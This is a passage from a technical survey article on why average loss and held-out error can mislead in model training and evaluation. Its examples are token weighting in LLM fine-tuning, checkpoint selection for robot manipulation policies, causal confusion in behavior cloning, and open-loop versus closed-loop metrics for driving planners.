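| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 42.3 |

The gain for LLaMA is small, and its accuracy on the kind of problem it trained on fell from 57.2% to 55.6%. The choice of tokens seems to matter. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on the same number of tokens, chosen by the model's uncertainty, gave 55.4%, about halfway between the two methods. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) likewise finds that leaving out a random 10% of tokens works worse than deliberately choosing which to leave out, with scores of 35.0% and 45.7% respectively on one competition test.

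These gains fit the idea that averaging dilutes the decisive tokens, but they don't prove it. The models trained on their own correct solutions, not an outside expert's. Training on fewer tokens also leaves the model freer to vary its wording and route to the answer, and Ruan and colleagues credit part of the improvement to this freedom.

### Averaging each part of an answer separately

If the decisive tokens always appear in the same part of an answer, no replacement test is needed. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) use this fixed position in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* to train a *guardrail*, a model that checks whether a user's request is safe. The guardrail writes an argument that the request is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then gives a label and, for unsafe requests, the words that make them unsafe. The arguments and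 comparison can take up 88 tokens, while the label is a single word, so in an ordinary average the label contributes about 1% of the loss.

Islam and colleagues average the loss within each part first and then add up the parts:

$$L=\lambda_r L_{\text{reasoning}}+\lambda_y L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_e L_{\text{explanation}}+\cdots$$

With weights of 0.1 on the average reasoning loss and 1 on the label loss, a one-token label counts 880 times as much as each of 88 reasoning tokens.

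The effect is clearest when reasoning is added to a guardrail that gave only the label and explanation. With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning lowered the score for detecting unsafe requests on one dataset from 83.9 to 77.8, out of 100. With the separate averages, the score rose to 87.1. Across two styles of reasoning and three training sets, the new loss improved 34 of 36 results. The new loss also includes terms that encourage the comparison to agree with the correct label, so the separate averages may not account for all of the improvement. However, removing those terms one at a time changed most results only slightly. The exact weights also mattered little, since setting them all to 1 gave a score of 88.1 on development data, compared with 87.9 for the chosen weights.

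### A limit for every example

An average over examples can hide failures just as an average over steps can. If 95 examples have a loss of 0.1 and five have a loss of 8, the average is just under 0.5. This meets a requirement that the average stay below 0.5, although five examples are far above that limit.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead applies the limit to each training example. The model still minimizes its usual average loss, but each example has its own penalty weight, which rises as long as that example exceeds the limit. Hard examples therefore get more and more weight, while easy ones get little. With a limit on the average, all examples share one weight.

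In one test, a small model had to score a relevant passage above nine irrelevant ones by a fixed margin. On the worst 5% of test examples, the constraint loss averaged 120 with a limit on the average loss across examples, and 2.4 with a limit on each example's loss. Making the limit on the average stricter improved the typical example but not the worst ones. Limiting each example's loss instead of the average also lowered the worst-5% loss from 18 to 9.4 in a test of choosing when to use a software tool, and from 0.31 to 0.09 in a test of refusing harmful requests.

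A limit on every example can be impossible to meet if one of them has a wrong label, so Hounie and colleagues also tested a version that loosens individual limits but penalizes doing so. Their method also doesn't prevent the other tokens in an answer from masking a serious error in one. In the tool-use test, the limit applied to the average log-probability per token, so a long answer could meet it despite such an error. All of their models had at most seven billion parameters.

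### Who decides what is critical?

In the robot tests, the vision-language model applied criteria from Huang and colleagues without checking whether an error in a marked interval makes the robot fail. Shifting each interval by up to 40% of its length left the correlation with success stable, so the exact boundaries didn't matter much.

Ruan and colleagues' test checks the consequences of a change but requires running the model again for every token. Shortcuts based on the loss take less computation but are less reliable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a high loss can't distinguish a hard reasoning step from a noisy token. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) examined tokens on which a student model kept disagreeing with its teacher. Only 3.5% of the candidate tokens measurably hurt results on a mathematics test when removed,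 and only 1.5% did so on an instruction-following test. None was strongly important on both.

Whether a token is critical also depends on the model. If a model would correct 35 after writing it, the 36 in Mia's solution isn't critical for that model. Ruan and colleagues found that labels from Qwen2.5-7B helped two related models, but less than those models' own labels did. The robot intervals, by contrast, were the same for all 27 policies because they came from the expert's video. Using the same intervals makes the scores comparable but can miss a policy's particular weakness.

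In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses in a model's own solutions. They stopped a solution after each token, had the model finish it 64 times, and recorded the share of correct answers. A *cliff token* is one at which that share drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for chance. While factoring 1,092, for example, one model wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there were wrong. To test whether these tokens cause failures, they restarted failed solutions just before or just after the first cliff token. For one model on school-level problems, 60% of the attempts restarted before the token succeeded, compared with 23% of those restarted after it.

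A person checking the solution might not mark the same token. In one solution, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, but the visible arithmetic error was elsewhere. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and reached the right answer. Overall, about a third of the solutions with a cliff still ended correctly. Finding the cliffs for seven small models on 230 problems took more than 4,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

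### Failures outside the marked steps

CI-MSE misses a failure that begins at an unmarked step. Cowling's arm that never left its rest position failed at the very start, where the marking instructions would normally exclude the expert's free movement. CI-MSE can also miss violations of conditions that must hold throughout a run. If a robot must never spill, any moment of the journey can be decisive, but the instructions allow only the visibly risky part to be marked. A robot can also break a required order by setting off toward the wrong object, long before it touches anything. Huang and colleagues themselves consider CI-MSE less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory. Even within the marked intervals, the median can hide a large error that affects only a minority of steps.

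Training only on the decisive part can damage the rest of the output. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) trained models on the final answer alone, with the reasoning present only as context. Accuracy improved clearly in four of five models, but the models often stopped producing the required format. For one model on school mathematics, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 99.8% to 59.1%. A program that reads the answer from between two markers would reject the other outputs, even if the number was right. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the whole text first and then on the answer.

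Another option is to give some steps extra weight without ignoring the others. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) does this for robot tasks such as inserting a cable, keeping every frame at or above its normal weight. *DAISS* (2026) gives more weight to the contact phases of a robot that guides a needle by ultrasound, and reports a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

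## Does low error on held-out demonstrations pick the robot that does the task?

Training a robot policy usually produces many candidates, because engineers save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals and repeat the training with other settings or more data. Testing every candidate on a real robot takes a lot of time, so engineers may instead keep the one with the lowest held-out loss, as they would with a photo classifier.

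Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, showed how badly this can go. (Their study is better known as robomimic.) They worked in simulation, where they could run each checkpoint 50 times. In one task an arm puts a square nut on a rod, and in another two arms move a hammer from one shelf to another. The table gives success rates in percent for policies with a short memory of recent observations:

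| Task | Lowest held-out loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on rod | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Hammer | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |

The best checkpoint's success rate is slightly inflated, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The last checkpoint wasn't chosen for its score, and it still succeeded at least ten times as often as the one with the lowest loss. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10% didn't help. The checkpoints with the lowest loss then succeeded in 2.7% and 0.7% of runs, while the best reached 80.7% and 64.0%.

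### A thousand trials per model

Kripner and Straka found the same problem with $\pi_{0.5}$, a newer and much larger policy that the company Physical Intelligence pretrained on data from many robots. They fine-tuned it on the chess task and ran each model in 1,000 simulated trials, enough to measure its success rate to within about three percentage points.

With 100 demonstrations, held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates and had more than doubled by the end of training. Success rose from zero to 10% over the same period. No model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, so anyone who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have picked a robot that never completes a move.

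Held-out action error did fall steadily during training, but errors of 22 to 24 mm corresponded to success rates from 8% to 48%. This comparison puts action error at a slight disadvantage, because only the success rates include the effect of the final training phase, when the learning rate falls. With 10,000 demonstrations, this phase raised one checkpoint's success rate from 29% to 60%.

Much of the 22 mm error is probably harmless, even though it looks large for a board with 31 mm squares. The scripted expert varies its speed and path between episodes to resemble a person, so even a perfect copy would often be in a different position from the expert at the same moment. This variation can hide a grasp error of a few millimeters, which is enough to topple the king.

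### How the loss can rise while the actions improve

A rising held-out loss normally means that a network is memorizing its training examples and getting worse at everything else. A policy that produces actions from random numbers may memorize without getting worse at everything else. Cowling explains that as such a network memorizes, it increasingly pulls any corrupted action toward one it has seen in training. This makes it worse at repairing unfamiliar actions, but its final action can still get closer to the expert's.

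The arithmetic is simplest for *flow matching*, the method behind $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA. During training, the computer mixes an expert action $a$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_r=(1-r)\,z+r\,a$$

Here $r$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean action). The network receives the mixture and the observation and must predict the direction $a-z$ from the noise to the action. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions step by step until it reaches an action.

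Suppose the network has memorized the action $\hat a$ for situations like the current one, while the expert in the held-out demonstration chose $a$. Whatever mixture it receives, it heads for $\hat a$. From $x_r$, this requires the direction $(\hat a-x_r)/(1-r)$, while the correct direction is $(a-x_r)/(1-r)$, which equals $a-z$. The error is therefore

$$\frac{\hat a-a}{1-r}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $\hat a$ is 0.6, the robot's action is off by only 0.1. But for a mixture that is 99% clean, the error in the direction is 10, and its square is 100. A network at an earlier stage of training might treat the nearly clean mixture as the action itself. Its squared error there is only about 1 (with noise of standard deviation 1), even if it would end up at 0.9 when it starts from pure noise. The earlier network then has the lower loss on nearly clean mixtures, but its action on the robot is off by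 0.4, four times as much.

Real networks memorize less completely, and their loss rises less. Cowling scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. For SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, held-out loss was lowest at the first checkpoint, regardless of the number of demonstrations, and then grew two- to fivefold. Action error stayed roughly the same when there were few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were many. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through training, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. ACT doesn't have this problem, because its loss is itself an action error.

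The policies that Mandlekar and colleagues tested instead predicted a mixture of bell curves over possible actions. As training narrows these curves, a small miss gives the expert's action a very low probability, so a similar effect may explain part of that result.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced the effect in simulated tasks with scripted experts that imitate the smooth, varied movements of people. In two tasks, held-out loss kept growing while success generally held steady or rose. Action error followed success more closely, but it flattened after 200,000 updates while success was still increasing. They also found that training on more demonstrations from the same expert could slightly lower success, even with a network four times as large.

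One explanation they consider is that an overfitted policy closely follows whichever demonstration is most similar to the current scene. This would keep the robot in familiar situations and so limit compounding error, even though the policy predicts new demonstrations less well. They haven't yet tested this directly.

### Four kinds of policy on a real arm

Even if the loss is misleading, action error might still help an engineer choose between policies. Cowling compared action error with a real robot arm's success at putting a green ball in a basket. ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were each trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, usually with several *seeds*, which determine the random choices in training. The comparison covers 82 final checkpoints and 930 rollouts.

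Within each type of policy, lower action error went with higher success. But more demonstrations both lower error and raise success, so the two would correlate somewhat even if error carried no information beyond the number of demonstrations. Cowling therefore simulated how strong the correlation would be if the number of demonstrations alone determined a policy's chance of success. The table also gives the correlation among policies trained on the same number of demonstrations.

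| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations (95% range) | With equal numbers of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
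| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

Every observed correlation is close to what the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and none of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Someone who knows how many demonstrations a policy was trained on therefore learns almost nothing more from its action error.

Part of the reason is noise in the robot tests. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the companion study that describes these tests, Cowling (2026) found that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes out of ten. That much noise could easily hide a weak relationship between error and success. For ACT, the differences between seeds were small enough to be chance, so there may have been no real differences to predict.

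SmolVLA's seeds did differ, mostly in whether the arm moved at all. With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

Across the types of policy, those with lower action error tended to do worse at the task. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. The lowest-ranked policy, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The ranking covers only five kinds of policy, and the number of scored steps differed between them, which favors those with shorter plans.

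The errors of SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared fairly because both cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, the errors were almost equal, at 4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for $\pi_{0.5}$, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Nearly all of this difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA failed to start moving the arm. When the arm did start, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%.

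### The arm that never starts

The most common failure in the study was that the arm never started. This happened with Diffusion Policy and in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts, but never with ACT or $\pi_{0.5}$. The policies' commands stayed close to the rest position, so the motors weren't at fault.

The cause seems to be idle time at the start of the recordings. The person typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving the arm, and these idle stretches made up 17.4% of all frames. Cowling cut them out and retrained Diffusion Policy. In four matched pairs of training conditions, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. In the main series of tests, run in dim light, Diffusion Policy's arm failed to start in 106 of 110 rollouts before the cut and in 15 of 150 after it.

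To check that the robot itself hadn't changed between the two series of tests, Cowling retrained one policy on the full demonstrations and tested it alongside the new policies. It failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts. But two other policies retrained on the full demonstrations started in 12 of 20, so the idle frames don't always keep a policy from starting.

Held-out demonstrations don't reveal this failure, and their idle frames even favor a policy that freezes, since staying still is correct in most of those frames. After the cut, the policies' held-out scores looked slightly worse, although the two sets of scores come from different frames and aren't strictly comparable.

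Cowling suggests the length of a policy's plans may matter. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, which is shorter than the typical wait, so in the first frames of most demonstrations the whole plan they learn to copy is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, so its plans usually include the start of the movement. But $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze.

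Faithful copying can't be the whole explanation either. At 30 frames per second, the typical wait lasts 84 frames. Diffusion Policy carries out 24 steps before it plans again, and in 60 of those 84 frames the person stayed still for at least the next 24 steps. If the policy couldn't tell the idle frames apart and copied the person's mixture of waiting and moving, it would have a 60/84, or 71%, chance of staying still for any one plan. It makes about 37 plans in a 30-second rollout, so it would stay still throughout only about one rollout in 250,000.

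The policies that froze must therefore have learned something more specific. They may have memorized small details that distinguish the earliest frames from later ones, and matched the scene on the table to the earliest frames. The effect of lighting gives this idea some support. The tests ran in roughly half the light of the recordings. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. SmolVLA improved only from 32 to 36.

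In rollouts where SmolVLA's arm started moving, action error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. Its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. The stronger correlation may again partly reflect the number of demonstrations, because success in the started rollouts rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200. Still, the results suggest that action error can track how well a policy handles the task once the arm moves, without predicting whether it will move.

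These results come from one task on one arm. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. This check would need no robot, but nobody yet knows whether it predicts which policies will get the arm moving.

### Shortcuts that work on recordings

Simulated cars had shown a similar failure years earlier. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive from a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car, for example at a red light, almost always stays stopped a moment later. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble restarting. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia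 problem*.

More recordings don't necessarily fix this problem, because most hours of driving repeat the same few behaviors. One remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual clues to how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light, instead of relying on the speed reading.

The inertia problem is a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so a policy that brakes whenever the light is on will match the recordings well. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light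 never brakes.

The same light appears in the held-out demonstrations, so low error on them can't show that the policy has found the real reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues showed this with the video game Pong by printing the expert's previous action on the screen as a small number. The policy with the number had a lower held-out loss than one without it, but it scored worse when playing the game.

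They try to find out which inputs the policy should ignore. They train a single network to work with any of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ inputs kept or blanked out. They then let it act with different inputs blanked out and estimate from the rewards which combination is best. Alternatively, they ask the expert about the situations where different combinations lead to the most different actions. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings.

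In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced many cases of causal confusion to policies that repeat the expert's previous action. A policy that receives the last two camera frames can often infer that action by comparing them. If a recorded car waits at a red light and then drives off, repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one when the car starts moving, but a policy that only does this will never leave the light.

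They looked for this habit in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the error in predicting the cloned policies' actions was about an eighth of the error for the expert's. Under some policies, another robot, Half-Cheetah, never moved from its resting position.

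To stop the policy from copying the previous action, Wen and colleagues added a second network that tries to reconstruct that action from the policy's internal features. Training penalizes the policy when the reconstruction succeeds. But some information about the previous action also helps predict the next one. The second network therefore receives the correct next action too, so that training doesn't push the policy to discard information the two actions share.

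For Hopper, this raised held-out action error more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but the average reward also rose, from 293 to 683. A further limit on how much information the policy could use raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Choosing by held-out error would have selected the policy with the lowest reward of the three.

Extra information can also help. For five of the six robots, policies that received two frames did better than those that received one. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a memory of recent observations raised success on the hammer task from 17.3% to 71.3%. But when they added the gripper's speed to the inputs, success fell to 8.7%. They suspect that the policy overfitted to information it didn't need. The gripper's speed also reveals much of the previous action, so the policy could have been copying that action.

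### What later work found

Later projects have looked for ways to remove shortcuts without asking an expert or measuring rewards. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) rely on engineers usually being able to choose how a run begins. Their algorithm varies the starting state to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a small arm.

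Predicting several actions at once also seems to help. *BPP* (2026) compares policies that receive a history of observations and predict either 10 or 50 actions at a time. On the expert's runs, the features inside both kinds of policy contained good information about earlier events. In the policies' own rollouts, the quality of this information dropped by a factor of 7.2 with 10-action chunks and 2.9 with 50-action chunks. The policies with shorter chunks were also much less successful. Longer chunks may discourage a policy from copying the last action, because doing so predicts the next action well but the next 50 poorly. Longer chunks aren't always enough, since SmolVLA often froze while planning 50 steps at a time.

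*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copying among the main difficulties of giving a robot policy a long memory. It adds that robot data are usually too scarce for a policy to learn which parts of a long history to ignore.

### Training on the policy's own rollouts

Shortcuts cause failures when the policy acts, so rollouts contain information that the expert's recordings lack. Kripner and Straka tested whether training on this information would improve their chess policy. They recorded 1,000 attempts by the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations, which had succeeded in 32% of trials. They then trained new policies on both the demonstrations and the attempts.

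The simplest method adds only the successful attempts to the training data. Another follows RECAP, a method that Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, and uses the failures too. A separate network learns to estimate how well a run is going at any moment. If the robot makes more progress over the next second than this network predicts, that moment gets a positive label. Otherwise, it gets a negative one, though the cutoff is adjustable. The policy receives the label as an extra input during training, and when running on the robot, it always receives the positive label. A simpler version labels every moment of a successful run positive and every moment of a failed run negative.

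Kripner and Straka also replaced the human corrections used in RECAP with an automatic coach. When a failure was imminent, the scripted expert took over, regrasped or placed the king, and handed control back. These are the success rates after about 79,000 updates:

| Training data | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9 |
| Plus successful attempts | 32.9 |
| Plus all attempts, labeled by progress | 30.0 |
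| Plus all attempts, labeled by outcome | 29.8 |
| Plus coached attempts, labeled by progress | 34.7 |
| Plus successful coached attempts | 28.9 |

Most of these differences are within the noise. The 34.7% success rate for coached attempts looks like a real gain on this set of trials. On an easier set, though, the same policy succeeded in 46% of trials, compared with 50% for the policy trained only on demonstrations. A larger experiment with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 attempts showed no gain either. The labels did have some effect, since giving the policy the negative label instead of the positive one lowered its success rate from 30% to 24%.

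Kripner and Straka note that the original RECAP made robots faster and more reliable on long real-world tasks. Their own results differ, but they don't show that RECAP fails in general. The original method also used labels during pretraining and had people correct the robot, while Kripner and Straka tested one task, with an automatic coach and a single training run per setting. Their network for judging progress was also hard to train, and a larger version memorized its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones.

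A policy may learn little from its own successful attempts because they show moves it could already make. Expert corrections, as in DAgger, do add something new. But the automatic coach supplied such corrections by taking over at the point of failure, and they still brought no consistent improvement.

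## Does driving close to the human's path mean obeying the rules of the road?

Driving researchers can compare how closely a policy matches human driving with how well it performs, and they can do this for far more policies than anyone could test on a real robot arm. A learned driver, or *planner*, usually outputs a path for the next few seconds. Researchers can score that path by measuring its distance from the one a human drove in the same situation, or by checking whether it meets conditions such as causing no collisions, staying on the drivable area and stopping at red lights.

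The usual distance measure is the *average displacement error*. If $y_t$ is the human's position at time $t$ and $\hat y_t$ the planned one, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\hat y_t-y_t\right\|.$$

Suppose a one-way street has two lanes, each 3.5 m wide, and the human drives in the right lane, 30 cm from the curb. A planned path that drifts half a meter to the right takes the car 20 cm over the curb. Another path moves into the empty left lane and ends 3.5 m from the human's, without breaking any rule. The first path has a much lower error. Even a car that follows the human's line exactly, but one second late, is 14 m behind at 50 km/h. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the recorded path isn't the only good one.

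### A planner that can't see the road

In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that planners that stayed closer to the human's path tended to drive worse in closed loop. In one scene, a rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human and drove well, while a planner with a more human-like path left the road. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, also reports that learned planners did best in open loop and a simple rule-based one did best in closed loop. The rule-based planner may have had an advantage, though, because the simulated traffic follows similar rules.

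*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests a small network whose only inputs are the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, its average path error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.46 m for UniAD, a much larger system that uses cameras. But its paths hit the edge of the road more often, in 2.93% of cases compared with 1.59% for UniAD. Going straight makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, so predicting that the car will carry on as before is usually accurate. When Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of another system, VAD, its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, the same as UniAD's with working cameras.

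Checking a single rule can also mislead. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still. Its path error rose to 6.16 m, but its rate of hitting the road edge fell from 2.47% to 1.23%. UniAD's optional last step, which moves the path away from other road users, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of hitting the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. A useful score therefore has to cover several rules and reward progress along the route.

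### Multiplying the rules

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that combines such conditions. The planner receives sensor data from one real moment and outputs a four-second path. A simulated car then follows this path while all other road users move as they did in the recording. The score for the scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

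- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
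- C (comfort) is 1 if the car accelerates and brakes smoothly enough, and 0 otherwise.

Because of the multiplication, good results elsewhere can't make up for breaking one of the first two rules. Suppose the path over the curb is perfect apart from leaving the drivable area. A plain average of the five terms would give it 0.8. A path that breaks neither rule but makes only 20% of the possible progress and brakes uncomfortably would average 0.64 and rank below the path over the curb. The NAVSIM formula gives the uncomfortable path 0.5 and the path over the curb 0.

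The benchmark then averages these scores over all scenes, so a planner that leaves the road in one scene out of 100 can still score up to 99 out of 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages over the whole dataset instead of to each scene. That would give UniAD 79.3 rather than its actual score of 83.4. A bad scene often breaks several conditions at once, and multiplying the averages penalizes the planner for that scene several times.

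NAVSIM also leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command scored 65.6. Four systems with cameras scored between 83.4 and 84.0, and the human drivers scored 94.8. But the original scoring formula has no term for red lights or stop signs, so a planner can run a red light without losing points for it.

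### Comparing NAVSIM with closed-loop driving

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation because the planner plans only once and other road users don't react to its car, even though NAVSIM simulates the car's motion. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes as 220 test routes through 44 kinds of traffic situation in the CARLA simulator.

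Its main measure, the Driving Score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits both violations scores 42 out of 100. The success rate is stricter, and *DriveDPO* (2025) explains that it counts only routes that the car finishes in time and without a traffic violation.

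In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results to see which open-loop scores correlate with good closed-loop driving. They compared path error with Driving Score for seven methods. UniAD had the lowest path error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst Driving Score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had a path error of 0.92 m and the best Driving Score, 65.9.

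For eight methods, they compared the NAVSIM score with Bench2Drive results. The table lists these methods from lowest to highest NAVSIM score:

| Method | NAVSIM score | Ego progress | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
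| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score is 0.90. UniAD's Driving Score is higher here than in the comparison of seven methods because that comparison used an older protocol, which also deducts points for driving too slowly.

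Both samples are tiny. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and Driving Score, but the seven pairs of numbers they print give about −0.14. Without TCP, which has both the highest error and the lowest Driving Score, the recalculated correlation becomes +0.37, so higher error would go with better driving. With only seven methods, a correlation of −0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.8 to +0.7. For the correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and closed-loop driving, which is based on eight methods, the range is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The data therefore support a real link between the NAVSIM score and closed-loop driving, but they can't show that path error is useless.

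Three methods, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, appear in both comparisons. Ranking them by path error exactly reverses their closed-loop order, while ranking them by NAVSIM score gives the correct order. This is only suggestive, because there are just three methods and they differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Most of the Driving Scores also probably come from a single run, and repeated runs of the same model can differ by about five points.

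The results from these eight methods also can't show that the NAVSIM score works because it multiplies its terms. Wang and colleagues found that adding the averages for drivable area and progress gives the same correlation of 0.90. Progress alone gives 0.83, and avoiding collisions alone gives only 0.45. That low figure doesn't mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term, too close together for it to distinguish them well.

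### Why the most cautious planner dropped in rank

SafeDrive had the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping a safe time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank on Bench2Drive to caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

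Their own numbers partly contradict this explanation. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the methods that overtook it on Driving Score. The Driving Score protocol also has a looser time limit and reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive beat both methods on every NAVSIM term that varied, so reweighting those terms could not correct the ranking.

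Caution could still be the cause if it matters only when other cars react. In NAVSIM, traffic follows the recording, so a car that keeps its distance from everyone is always safe. In Bench2Drive, such a car may wait for a gap that never comes. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) lists stalling as one of three important failures in closed loop, along with driving toward a predicted conflict and braking abruptly. The inertia problem can also keep a car from moving off. But nobody has published a breakdown of SafeDrive's failed routes in this comparison, and its lower rank might come from differences in its setup for the two benchmarks.

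### Starting from somewhere the human wasn't

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025), a larger study with more uniform test conditions, compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for 83 planners in nuPlan. Path error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score, while a rule-based score like NAVSIM's had a correlation of 0.83.

They raised this to 0.89 by adding a second stage to the test. After scoring the planner's first four-second path, they test it on situations from four seconds later, with the car in a slightly different place from the human's or moving at a different speed. For planners that use cameras, software generates the images in advance. The situations closest to where the planner's first path ended count most. This stage tests, without simulating the whole drive, whether the planner can recover from its own deviations, which are the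 source of compounding error.

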